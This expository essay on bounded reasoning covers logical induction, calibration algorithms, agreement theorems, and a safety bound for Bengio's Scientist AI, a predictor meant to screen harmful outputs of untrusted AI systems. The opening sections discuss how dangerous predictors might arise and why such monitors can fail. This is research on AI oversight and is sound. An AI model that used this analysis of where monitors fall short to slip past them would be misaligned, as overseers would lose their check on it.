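If we group randomly initialised Predictors by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make a group's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share of each group is therefore at most C × R, so the overall share is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

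The hard part is showing that C and R are small. For R, the paper's example is a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, where the safeguard would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But a network's errors are rarely independent. One false belief about which advice is harmless could cause all of them, and if one Predictor in a hundred had that belief, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but without it the case for a small R is an informal argument about how rare coordinated errors should be. The argument for a small C is that training gets no signal that favours dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.

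Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, likewise argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors. A commenter on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* summarises the opposite view, that the model that best predicts the data probably pursues goals because goal-directed reasoning is more general than a collection of rules of thumb. Predictors with goals could be rare overall and still be common among the best ones. The theorem allows for this because it applies to each level of performance separately, but that means R has to be small even among the best predictors, which is the point in dispute.

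The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior's forecast of harm, so it gives no protection against hazards the posterior misses. It doesn't cover misuse or interactions between several Predictors. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of performance would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

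Other critics doubt the system would be useful even if it worked. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter weaker than the AI it protects can't reliably block all harmful prompts. If the Scientist AI is equally capable, the paper asks why anyone would still use the untrusted AI, since the two would probably cost about the same to run. One answer is that people want AI systems that act. Bengio accepted this in an interview with Robert Wiblin, and said that in the short term his predictor could improve the monitors companies already use on such systems. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and other controls, so that safety doesn't depend on it alone.

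The case for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. The 2026 paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. In September 2026, LawZero received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, as BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction.

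## Coherence against bettors with limited computing power

The classical Dutch book argument puts no limit on what the bettor can calculate. Coherence therefore requires a credence of 0 or 1 in "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7", as in the earlier example of the 2,000-digit number. A reasoner with no practical way to calculate the digit would sensibly assign a credence of 0.10 instead.

This reasoner has all the information needed to settle the question but hasn't worked out the answer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, contrast this logical uncertainty with uncertainty about a hidden coin toss. The reasoner can become more certain of the digit only by thinking longer, which wouldn't help with the coin. The same problem arises when one program has to predict another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes programs that cooperate with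 another program only if they can prove that it will cooperate with them. Until a program finds such a proof, it may need a degree of confidence about what the other will do.

Richard Pettigrew's weaker standard for a certain loss would permit 0.10, but it doesn't specify which impossible worlds should still be treated as possible. Logical induction does specify this, and it also limits the bettor's computing time.

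### Sentences as shares

Logical induction replaces the tickets of the Dutch book argument with shares in a market that opens once a day. The reasoner buys and sells shares in each sentence at a price equal to its credence in that sentence. A share is worth 1 euro if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

Meanwhile, a separate program slowly proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have found every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The worlds still open on day n are all the ways of marking sentences true or false that follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agree with the theorems proved so far. Many of these worlds are mathematically impossible, but they stay open until a proof excludes them.

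The bettors are programs called traders. On day n, each trader writes an order, such as "buy 3 shares in A and sell 2 in B", within a time limit polynomial in n. The number of shares can depend on current and past prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't. We calculate these gains and losses at each time by valuing the trader's shares in every world still open. Suppose a share in a sentence always costs €0.50, the sentence is proved on day 20, and a trader buys one share a day from day 1. By day 19, it has spent €9.50 on shares that are worthless in some open worlds, and this is the most it can lose. From day 20 on, each share is worth €1 in every open world. The trader is therefore €10 ahead on day 20 and exploits the market by gaining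 another €0.50 every day after that.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. Ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each cost €5 and are worth at least €10 in every world that the proof leaves possible.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A reasoner whose prices satisfy the criterion is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute such prices for any program that lists theorems in this way.

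### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm starts with a list of every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid order within its limit, it trades nothing that day. The list therefore contains every polynomial-time trader. On day n, only the first n traders on the list can trade.

The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 euro, 2 euros, 3 euros and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some open world. It then adds up all the orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most 2 euros, so if any one trader could make unlimited gains, the whole pool would make unlimited gains too.

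It remains to find prices at which the pool gains nothing. Consider this adjustment for each sentence:

new price = old price + number of shares the pool wants to buy,

with the result kept between 0 and 1. Because the orders are continuous, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the pool has no net order for a sentence unless it wants to buy at 1 or sell at 0, and neither of those trades can make money.

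Here is a toy round with two sentences, "the digit is a 7" at price a and "the digit is not a 7" at price b. Trader 1 trades to push the sum of the prices toward 1. Trader 2 trades as if the digit is a 7 one time in ten. Trader 3 trades as if it is a 7 half the time, but has only a quarter of the weight. Negative orders are sales.

| Trader | Order for "a 7" | Order for "not a 7" | Trade at a = 0.18, b = 0.82 |
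|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − a − b | 1 − a − b | None |
| 2 | 0.1 − a | 0 | Sells 0.08 shares in "a 7" |
| 3 | (0.5 − a)/4 | 0 | Buys 0.08 shares in "a 7" |
| Total | 1.225 − 2.25a − b | 1 − a − b | None |

Setting both totals to zero gives prices of 0.18 and 0.82. These prices are coherent because of trader 1, which does not predict the digit. Trader 2's sale cancels trader 3's purchase, so whatever the digit is, one gains exactly what the other loses.

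If the market repeats this round with new digits and a tenth of them are 7s, trader 3 loses 0.0064 euros per round on average. Its copies with small budgets run out of money first, and those with larger budgets have less weight. With a tenth of its original weight, trader 3 can hold the price only at 0.11. The market learns as traders with bad strategies lose influence on the price.

Repeating the adjustment doesn't always find the right prices. In this example, if both prices start at 0.50, they end up alternating between both being 0 and both being 1. The algorithm instead tries every combination of fractions until it finds one at which the pool can gain at most 2^−n euros on day n. The pool's gains over all days then add up to less than 1 euro, so no trader in it can exploit the market.

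The continuity requirement also makes it possible to price paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today". Traders want to buy this sentence at 49 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents, because it is then false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. Because their orders must change continuously with the price, some price near 50 cents will balance them.

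The same sentence shows that a logical inductor can't run in polynomial time. If it did, a trader could calculate each day's price in advance, buy if it was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, and gain at least 50 cents every time. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves similar results for ordinary asset prices. For any trading program that gives exact orders, he constructs a sequence of prices on which every purchase or short sale loses money. For example, if a program holds one share, then shorts one, then stops, the prices would be 100, 90 and 99, and the program would lose 10 and then 9. But a trader who has the program that generates the prices can profit at every step, as long as the price always moves. The advantage therefore goes to whichever side can calculate the other's next move, and a logical inductor has this advantage only because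 the traders have less computing time.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion. These are the main ones.

| Property | What holds | In what sense |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The credence in each sentence approaches a limit. | For each sentence separately, with no computable deadline |
| Coherence | One probability distribution over the worlds that fit the axioms yields all the limits. | For the limits, not for the credences on any particular day |
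| Learning before proof | If a polynomial-time program can write out a sequence of theorems, the credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1. | From some unknown day onwards, however long the proofs are |
| Statistical patterns | For a sequence of far digits of π, the credence in "the nth digit in the sequence is a 7" on day n approaches 0.10. | Only if no trader can pick out digits where 7s are more or less common |
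| Calibration | Of the sentences given a credence of about 0.80, the share that are true approaches 80%. | If the share converges; otherwise it only keeps returning to about 80% |
| Self-trust | The expected future credence approaches the present one, as the martingale property requires. | In the limit, along a sequence of sentences |

Each proof describes a trader that would exploit any market without the property. For example, if the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining more than 20 cents each time. Its risk would be limited because it would never hold more than one share. The criterion rules out such exploitation, so the price must converge.

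A similar argument explains learning before proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, we can prove "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, which may take far more than n days. If the price of the nth sentence on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and repeat. Prices therefore have to reflect the pattern long before the individual proofs arrive.

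The qualification about calibration is needed because, for some sequences of sentences, no reasonable credences would look calibrated throughout. Suppose the first sentence says that some far digit of π is even, the next 10 all say this about a second far digit, the next 100 about a third, the next 1,000 about a fourth, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every sentence a credence of 0.50. But if the fourth of these digits is even, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the fifth is odd, the share falls to 10% or less after the next 10,000. The guarantee is stronger when the reasoner can learn whether earlier sentences were true before it has to judge the next one, because the reasoner's average error then approaches zero.

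### Eventually, but nobody can say when

These guarantees put almost no constraint on the prices on any particular day. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first trillion days with random numbers, it would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader could make only a limited profit in that time.

We also can't calculate how long to wait. Suppose we could compute, for any sentence, a day by which its price would rise above 99 cents and stay there if it were a theorem, and similar deadlines for 99.9 cents and so on. Logical inductors never become certain of a sentence that the axioms don't prove, so a sentence that isn't a theorem would eventually miss a deadline. By searching for a proof and checking deadlines at the same time, we could always find out whether a sentence was a theorem, and no algorithm can do that for arithmetic.

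The limiting credences are also not computable, because they meet both conditions of the weaker framework, and Mercier and colleagues showed that no computable credences can. They can violate the limit rule that this framework drops, so a logical inductor can become certain of every instance of a general law without becoming certain of the law itself. No computable method can avoid this problem while approaching coherent credences, because none can approach credences that are coherent and also follow the limit rule.

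The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it runs an ever-growing list of traders and searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this and compare it to Solomonoff's universal prior rather than to practical methods. They hope it will inspire faster methods, as they think Solomonoff's idea of weighting many predictors did. The construction also works with less capable traders, such as those limited to linear time, which reduces the computation needed but weakens the guarantees. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also establishes no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

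A logical inductor also makes no decisions, even about which questions to work on, and users can't direct it to concentrate on one digit of π. Using its credences to choose actions can leave mistakes uncorrected. If its credences wrongly imply that taking a bridge would be a disaster, an agent that relies on them will never take the bridge. Bets about what happens on the bridge then never pay out, so no trader can profit by correcting the mistake.

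### From beliefs to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this problem by judging agents only on the rewards they receive. In each round, the agent picks one option from a list, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory makes no use of the rewards that the other options would have given.

This matters when an offer depends on the agent itself. In one of their examples, option 0 always pays 0.5. Option 1 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0 in this situation, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to choose. If that was option 0, it would know that option 1 pays more and choose option 1. If it was option 1, it would know that option 1 pays nothing and choose option 0. So no such agent can always choose what it knows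 to be best.

In place of traders, the theory has hypotheses. Each one recommends an option in every round and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent can go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

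Suppose that in round t the agent can take a fixed payment or bet on binary digit number 2^t of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. The fixed payments alternate between 0.4 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed payment and promises exactly that amount. Because the reward always matches the promise, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least the fixed payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true for any promise below 0.5. In the long run, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.5 in rounds where the payment is 0.4 and at least 0.6 in rounds where it is 0.6, and its rewards must average at least 0.55. It can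 achieve this only by almost always betting on the digit when the payment is 0.4 and taking the payment when it is 0.6.

The same reasoning applies to the self-referential offer. A hypothesis that recommends option 0 and promises 0.5 always keeps its promise, so the agent learns to choose option 0 nearly every time.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis can bid up to the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but a small allowance lets them try again. For instance, hypothesis i could receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. After 1,000 rounds, hypothesis 1 has received about 7.5, and its total grows without limit. But all the allowances in round 1,000 add up to less than 0.002, so their effect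 on the average estimate disappears over time.

This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no such agent can run within the same time limit as its hypotheses.

Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They may not learn to cooperate, however, because the theorem allows almost any pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could guarantee for itself by a fixed choice.

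The theory's guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the agent considers only the current round's reward, so the rule about testing is dangerous when mistakes are irreversible. If a hypothesis predicts a large reward for drinking from an unlabelled bottle, the agent may have to drink from it to test the hypothesis. A logical inductor's credences are coherent in the limit, but the theory doesn't guarantee this for the agent's estimates. Whether one criterion could provide both the theory's guarantees and coherence is an open question.

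### Checking small groups

For a finite list of propositions, we can limit the bettor more simply. A bettor who can combine bets on any number of propositions will exploit every incoherence, but checking for full coherence is NP-complete. Dragonevskiy therefore considers bettors who can bet on at most k related propositions at once. Such a bettor's largest guaranteed gain per unit staked is the largest distance between the credences in any such group of propositions and the nearest coherent credences for that group.

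For fixed k, we can calculate this in polynomial time. A hundred propositions form 161,700 groups of three, and each group has at most eight combinations of true and false. But there are about 17 trillion groups of ten, so only small values of k are practical. We also need to know which combinations are possible within each group, which can be hard to work out because even a single long sentence may be a hidden contradiction. Dragonevskiy limits the groups to instances of known rules, such as a claim and its negation, or two claims and their conjunction.

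A set of credences can be incoherent even if every pair in it is coherent. Suppose the ferry will dock at exactly one of three piers, and a reasoner gives each pier a credence of 0.5. Any two of these credences are coherent, since the ferry can't dock at both piers and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But all three sum to 1.5. A bettor who sells the reasoner one ticket on each pier takes in €1.50 and pays out €1, gaining €0.50, or about €0.17 per ticket.

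Checks on larger groups are stricter. For example, in a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, the reasoner might give each ticket a 0.10 credence of winning.

| Largest group the bettor can use | Guaranteed profit per unit staked |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.09 |

These credences pass every check on groups of up to ten, although they add up to 10 instead of 1. As k grows, the guaranteed profit never falls, and it equals the full arbitrage profit when a bettor can use the whole list.

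Credences that pass only local checks can still behave like probabilities when the questions are simple. In the pier example, we can give a weight of 0.5 to each world where the ferry docks at one pier, and −0.5 to the world where it docks at none. The weights sum to 1, and any question about one or two piers gets an answer between 0 and 1. For example, the weight of "neither pier 1 nor pier 2" is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A negative weight appears only when we ask about all three piers together. Weights that behave like a probability distribution in this limited way are called a pseudo-distribution.

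Dragonevskiy notes that Boaz Barak and David Steurer had already proposed pseudo-distributions as a model of the beliefs of a Bayesian with limited computing power. Their version, called sum-of-squares, also requires certain squared quantities to have a non-negative average, as they would under any real probability distribution. The pier example fails this test. If N is the number of piers where the ferry docks, the average of (N − 1)² is 3 × 0.5 × 0 + (−0.5) × 1 = −0.5. This average depends only on the probabilities for single piers and pairs, so the test detects the incoherence without looking at all three piers together.

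Local coherence also gives some protection in longer arguments. Suppose each step combines the previous conclusion with one further premise, which has a credence of at least 0.99. The new conclusion can be false only if the previous conclusion or the premise is false, so the doubt about it (one minus its credence) should be at most the sum of the doubts about those two. If the reasoner's credences break this rule by at most 0.005 at each step, Dragonevskiy's bound implies that doubt about the conclusion grows by at most 0.015 per step. If the argument starts from a claim with credence 0.98, its conclusion after ten steps will still have a credence of at least 0.83, but after 66 steps the bound no longer guarantees a credence above zero.

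## Guarantees of calibration and of agreement

Reasoners with coherent credences can still be badly calibrated or disagree. Other theorems describe when credences will match observed frequencies, and when reasoners who talk to each other will reach the same credences.

### What a Bayesian expects of itself

Suppose the islander forecasts every evening whether tomorrow's ferry will be late, and conditions on each day's outcome. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian who does this expects to be well calibrated. Oakes (1985) explains that "expects" here means the forecaster's own prior gives probability 1 to being well calibrated.

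Each forecast is her credence that the ferry will be late, given everything that has happened so far. She therefore expects the difference between the outcome (1 if late, 0 if not) and the forecast to be zero on average, whatever happened before. Over all the days on which she said 0.3, these differences should average out to zero in the long run, just as a gambler's average profit on fair bets tends to zero.

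The argument holds only if the forecaster gets feedback. Suppose she thinks the chance of a late ferry is either 0.9 every day or 0.1 every day, with equal credence in each, and never learns whether the ferry was late. She will forecast 0.5 every day, even though she is certain that the ferry will be late on either 90% or 10% of days in the long run.

Calibration also requires the right prior. The reasoner who considered only chances of 0.3 and 0.8 was certain she would be calibrated, but she ended up forecasting 0.3 for a ferry that was late half the time. After any record that her prior allows, a Bayesian still gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, so conditioning can never lead her to conclude that her forecasts will stay wrong. Dawid called the implications for the theory of coherence "destructive".

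A better prior can't solve the problem, because Oakes proved that no prior makes a forecaster calibrated on every sequence. An opponent can use Putnam's trick and make the ferry late whenever the forecast probability of lateness is below 0.5 and punctual otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5, and forecasts of the same value are always off in the same direction.

### Calibration without a prior

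Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided this problem in 1998 by having the forecaster draw its forecast at random. The opponent may know the method and the odds but must choose the weather before the draw. They proved that such a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, without a prior.

Calibration is hard to control day by day, because whether 0.4 was a good forecast depends on all the other days with the same forecast. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, explains that Foster and Vohra therefore worked with the Brier score, which adds up over days. Suppose it rained on 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.4. Replacing 0.4 with 0.6 on all those days would have lowered their average score by (0.6 − 0.4)², or 0.04. A forecaster's swap regret is the largest reduction in total score that such replacements could have achieved. A forecaster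 without swap regret is calibrated, and Foster and Vohra's algorithm brings the swap regret per day close to zero.

A simpler method shows why randomness helps. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, up to 1. For each forecast, it tracks a surplus, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number expected at that probability. The surplus for 0 can't be negative, and the surplus for 1 can't be positive. So there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a surplus of zero or more and the higher one has a surplus of zero or less.

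Say 0.4 has a surplus of 6 and 0.5 has a surplus of −3. The forecaster then says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. We can measure the total error by the sum of the squared surpluses. Apart from a term that is never more than 1, the expected change in this sum is:

- if it rains, 2 × (1/3 × 6 × 0.6 − 2/3 × 3 × 0.5) = 0.4
- if it stays dry, 2 × (−1/3 × 6 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 3 × 0.5) = 0.4

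The weather makes no difference, so the opponent has nothing to exploit. The remaining 0.4 comes from the gap between the two forecasts, and a finer scale makes it smaller.

Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025) report in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* that Foster and Vohra's method needs about 1/ε³ rounds to reach an average error of ε. Ignoring constants, that is a thousand rounds for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. The method's total error over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), or about T^0.667. This has improved only slightly since, to a recent bound of T^0.663 cited by Fishelson and Mohri (2026) in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*. Peng cites a proof that no method can do better than T^0.543.

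A calibration guarantee that requires no knowledge of the weather doesn't ensure informative forecasts, since always stating the base rate is calibrated too. Aiming for calibration can even make forecasts worse. Suppose a forecaster has said 0.4 on ten days, six of which were rainy, and then learns that the next five days will be dry. If it says 0.4 on each of those days too, the record shows rain on 6 days out of 15, which is exactly 40%. Honest forecasts of 0 would have left the 0.4 forecasts miscalibrated, but their squared error would have been 0 on each of the five days instead of 0.16. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, make the related point that methods for online calibration don't optimise any score for the individual rounds, so their guarantee need not hold for other standards of good prediction.

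### Many events at once

If the islander wants to know about rain in several towns, the forecast is a list of probabilities. Calibrating each town's forecasts separately is fairly easy, but it can mislead her. Suppose the forecast for North Town is always 0.5, and the forecast for South Town is 0.2 on half of all days and 0.8 on the rest. Each town's forecasts match its own record, but it rains in North Town on exactly the days when South Town's forecast is 0.8. The islander always visits the town with the lower forecast, so she goes to North Town only on those days, and it rains on every trip.

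Full calibration would reveal this, because it groups together only the days with exactly the same list of forecasts. But the number of possible groups grows quickly. If forecasts are made in steps of 0.1, one town has 11 possible forecasts and ten towns have 11^10 possible lists, or about 26 billion. The classical methods search over a grid of such lists, so the time they need grows exponentially with the number of towns. It also grows exponentially with the number of possible answers to a single question, such as which word comes next in a text.

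Peng found the first method for such questions whose time grows only polynomially with the number of answers, d, at any fixed accuracy. The method uses about log(d)/ε² sub-forecasters. Each one reports how often each answer occurred in some recent period, and these periods differ enormously in length. Each day the method picks one sub-forecaster at random and repeats its forecast.

This works even though some sub-forecasters may do badly. The frequencies over a whole year are poor forecasts if the weather comes in long wet and dry spells. But then the weather varies less within each spell than over the year, which leaves less uncertainty for sub-forecasters with shorter periods. Peng measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is at most log d at the start and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of sub-forecasters can do badly.

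Fishelson and Mohri's method is simpler still. After each day, it stores a weighted average of all outcomes so far, giving the latest a weight of 1, the one before it 1/3, the one before that 1/5, and so on. If the first three days were wet, dry and wet, the stored averages are 1, 0.25 and 0.78. For the fourth day, it picks one of these at random using the same weights, so it forecasts 0.78 with probability 65%, 0.25 with 22% and 1 with 13%.

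The table gives the number of rounds each method needs to reach an average error of ε, omitting logarithmic factors in the exponent. O stands for an unspecified constant multiple.

| Method | d yes/no events | One question with d answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classical grid | (1/ε)^O(d) | (1/ε)^O(d) |
| Peng | Not covered | d^O(1/ε²) |
| Fishelson and colleagues | exp(O(d/ε²)) | d^O(1/ε²) |
| Fishelson and Mohri | d^O(1/ε) | d^O(1/ε) |

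With all constants set to 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 for 100 towns takes 10^20 rounds instead of 10^100. But the constants in Fishelson and Mohri's proof are not 1. The average error after T rounds is at most 18γ/ln T, where γ depends on the type of forecast and grows no faster than log d. Even if γ were 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take about 10^78 rounds. The method may do much better on ordinary data, but the theorem doesn't show this.

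For one question with d answers, Peng proved that any method needs at least d^Ω(log(1/ε)) rounds, where Ω(x) means at least some positive constant times x. No method can therefore take time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Fishelson and colleagues strengthened this result by proving that, if d is large enough, the number of rounds must grow exponentially with at least the sixth root of 1/ε.

Peng's limit applies even to a forecaster who knows the true probabilities every day. If those probabilities keep changing, reporting them honestly may not help, because each list of probabilities comes up too rarely for the observed frequencies to match it. In a large space, a poor result on the strictest test of calibration may therefore show only that the forecasts varied.

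### Testing only what decisions need

The islander choosing between two towns needs much less than full calibration. Decision calibration is enough for her. It groups the days by whether she would go north or south based on the forecasts, and requires the forecasts to be right on average within each group. With ten towns, there would be ten groups instead of 26 billion.

Fishelson and Mohri give the example of a planner who earns $100 from an outdoor picnic if it stays dry, loses $900 if it rains, and gets nothing if she cancels. She should go ahead whenever the chance of rain is below 10%. If the forecasts average 5% on the days she goes ahead, and it rains on 5% of those days, she earns an average of $50 per picnic, as she expected.

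This protects only the decisions that someone thought to test. Suppose forecasts of 0.02 and 0.08 are equally common, but it rains on 8% of the days with a forecast of 0.02 and on 2% of the days with a forecast of 0.08. The picnic planner goes ahead on all of these days and notices nothing wrong. A more cautious planner, who cancels if the forecast is above 0.05, would go ahead on the days when rain is more likely and cancel on the days when it is less likely.

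For yes/no outcomes, Fishelson and Mohri cite weaker forms of calibration that work for decision-makers with unknown goals and take less time to achieve. With many outcomes, such results assume that people respond smoothly to the forecast or have a limited number of actions. Without such assumptions, full calibration is needed, because the calibration error equals the largest discrepancy that any bounded test of this kind could find.

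Even full calibration guarantees decision-makers less than it may seem to. In the long run, a planner who follows calibrated rain forecasts is sure to do about as well as if she had picked the one choice that was best on average and made it every day, but a forecaster who knows only how often it rains can give her the same guarantee.

### Agreeing to disagree

Pooling rules take the differences between reasoners as given, but in 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that rational reasoners can't differ under certain conditions. If two of them have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, both know that they both know them, and so on without end. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example of two people who both know that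 they disagree, which the theorem allows because their disagreement isn't common knowledge.

Talking can create common knowledge, as in this example adapted from Aumann. A ferry is equally likely to dock at any of four piers, numbered 1 to 4 in a row. Ana and Ben want to know whether it is at either end of the row. Ana can see only whether it is at one of the first two piers or one of the last two, and Ben can see only whether it is at pier 4. The ferry docks at pier 1.

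1. Ana says 1/2. She would have said the same if the ferry had been in the other half, so Ben learns nothing.
2. Ben sees that pier 4 is empty and says 1/3. Ana already knew that the ferry wasn't there, so she stays at 1/2.
3. Ana says 1/2 again. If the ferry had been at pier 3, Ben's answer would have told her so, and she would now have said 0. Ben concludes that it is at pier 1 or 2, and moves to 1/2.

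With finitely many worlds, such conversations always end in agreement. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two reasoners with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound doesn't depend on the number of worlds, so agreeing to within 0.1 with probability 95% takes at most 2,000 messages whether there are eight worlds or 2^100. When he began work on the problem, Aaronson suspected that reaching agreement could take as long as telling each other everything.

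The proof uses the square of a reasoner's credence in each world, averaged over all worlds and weighted by the prior. After Ben hears Ana's credence and updates on it, her credence equals the average of the credences he might now have, by the martingale property. The average square of his new credence therefore equals the average square of hers plus the average squared gap between them. As long as they still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε² to the average square. The average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

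Aaronson points out that this is very unlike human arguments. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. After Alice tells Bob her estimate, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average.

The bound limits only the number of messages, and exact Bayesians would still have to calculate averages over all 2^100 worlds. Aaronson also describes a method for reasoners who can only sample worlds. Its running time doesn't depend on the size of the space, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1. The success probability of 1 − δ is also calculated under the shared prior, so the two reasoners, like Dawid's forecaster, are justified in expecting success but may fail if their prior is wrong.

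### Without a common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how long people and AI systems would take to agree on what they value. A revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), doesn't assume a common prior. For N agents who have to agree on M quantities, each defined on a space of up to D worlds, it gives an upper bound on the number of messages of order

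MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two agents and one quantity, this is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²). The new term, D, grows linearly with the number of worlds and therefore exponentially with the number of questions. With 100 yes/no questions, D is about 10^30.

In Nayebi's method, the agents announce their expectations until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's method. The argument assumes that while agents disagree, their messages will keep ruling out worlds for at least one of them. This doesn't seem to hold in general. If two people have no private information and both know that one started from 0.4 and the other from 0.7, hearing these numbers again rules out nothing, so conditioning changes neither belief, and one of them would have to give up their prior for them to agree.

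It is also unclear whether the exponential scaling is necessary. For communication of any kind, Nayebi proves only that some cases need at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, a bound that doesn't depend on D. The proof that D matters covers only methods that construct a common prior in one particular way and in which no single bit changes any likelihood ratio by more than a fixed factor. A different kind of method might avoid it.

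Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages do far worse. Nayebi's upper bound on their running time is exponential in D, and so doubly exponential in the number of questions. Even two agents who share a prior and want to agree only to within 0.5 with probability 0.5 could need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. That figure is for a method in which the agents must be hard for an observer to distinguish from perfect Bayesians.

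Nayebi also proves that sampling-based methods take exponential time in some cases. Two priors can differ only about a world with probability around e^−D, which takes about e^D samples to find. But such priors give almost the same average for any quantity between 0 and 1, so the agents would begin in near agreement. The example matters mainly when the rare world is a catastrophe that barely changes the average.

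Nayebi's suggestions for avoiding these difficulties follow from the bounds. People could settle on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all of them, use the structure of a task to reduce the number of relevant worlds, and focus testing on the cases where mistakes are dangerous.

### Calibration in place of a shared prior

The agents in Nayebi's model never find out who was right. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) consider a doctor and an AI model that discuss one patient after another and learn the outcome each time. For each patient, the two take turns stating a probability until their numbers are within ε of each other. Neither has to be a Bayesian or know the other's prior.

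The doctor and the model must each satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. Consider all the patients for whom the doctor said 0.3 in one round and the model replied 0.5 in the next. About half of them should turn out to have the disease, and for any other pair of successive predictions, in any round, the fraction should likewise be close to the second prediction. The condition depends only on the last two predictions, not on the whole conversation, so it is practical to enforce. Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to make any predictive model satisfy it approximately, whoever the model talks to. It remains an assumption that people, such as the doctor, satisfy it too.

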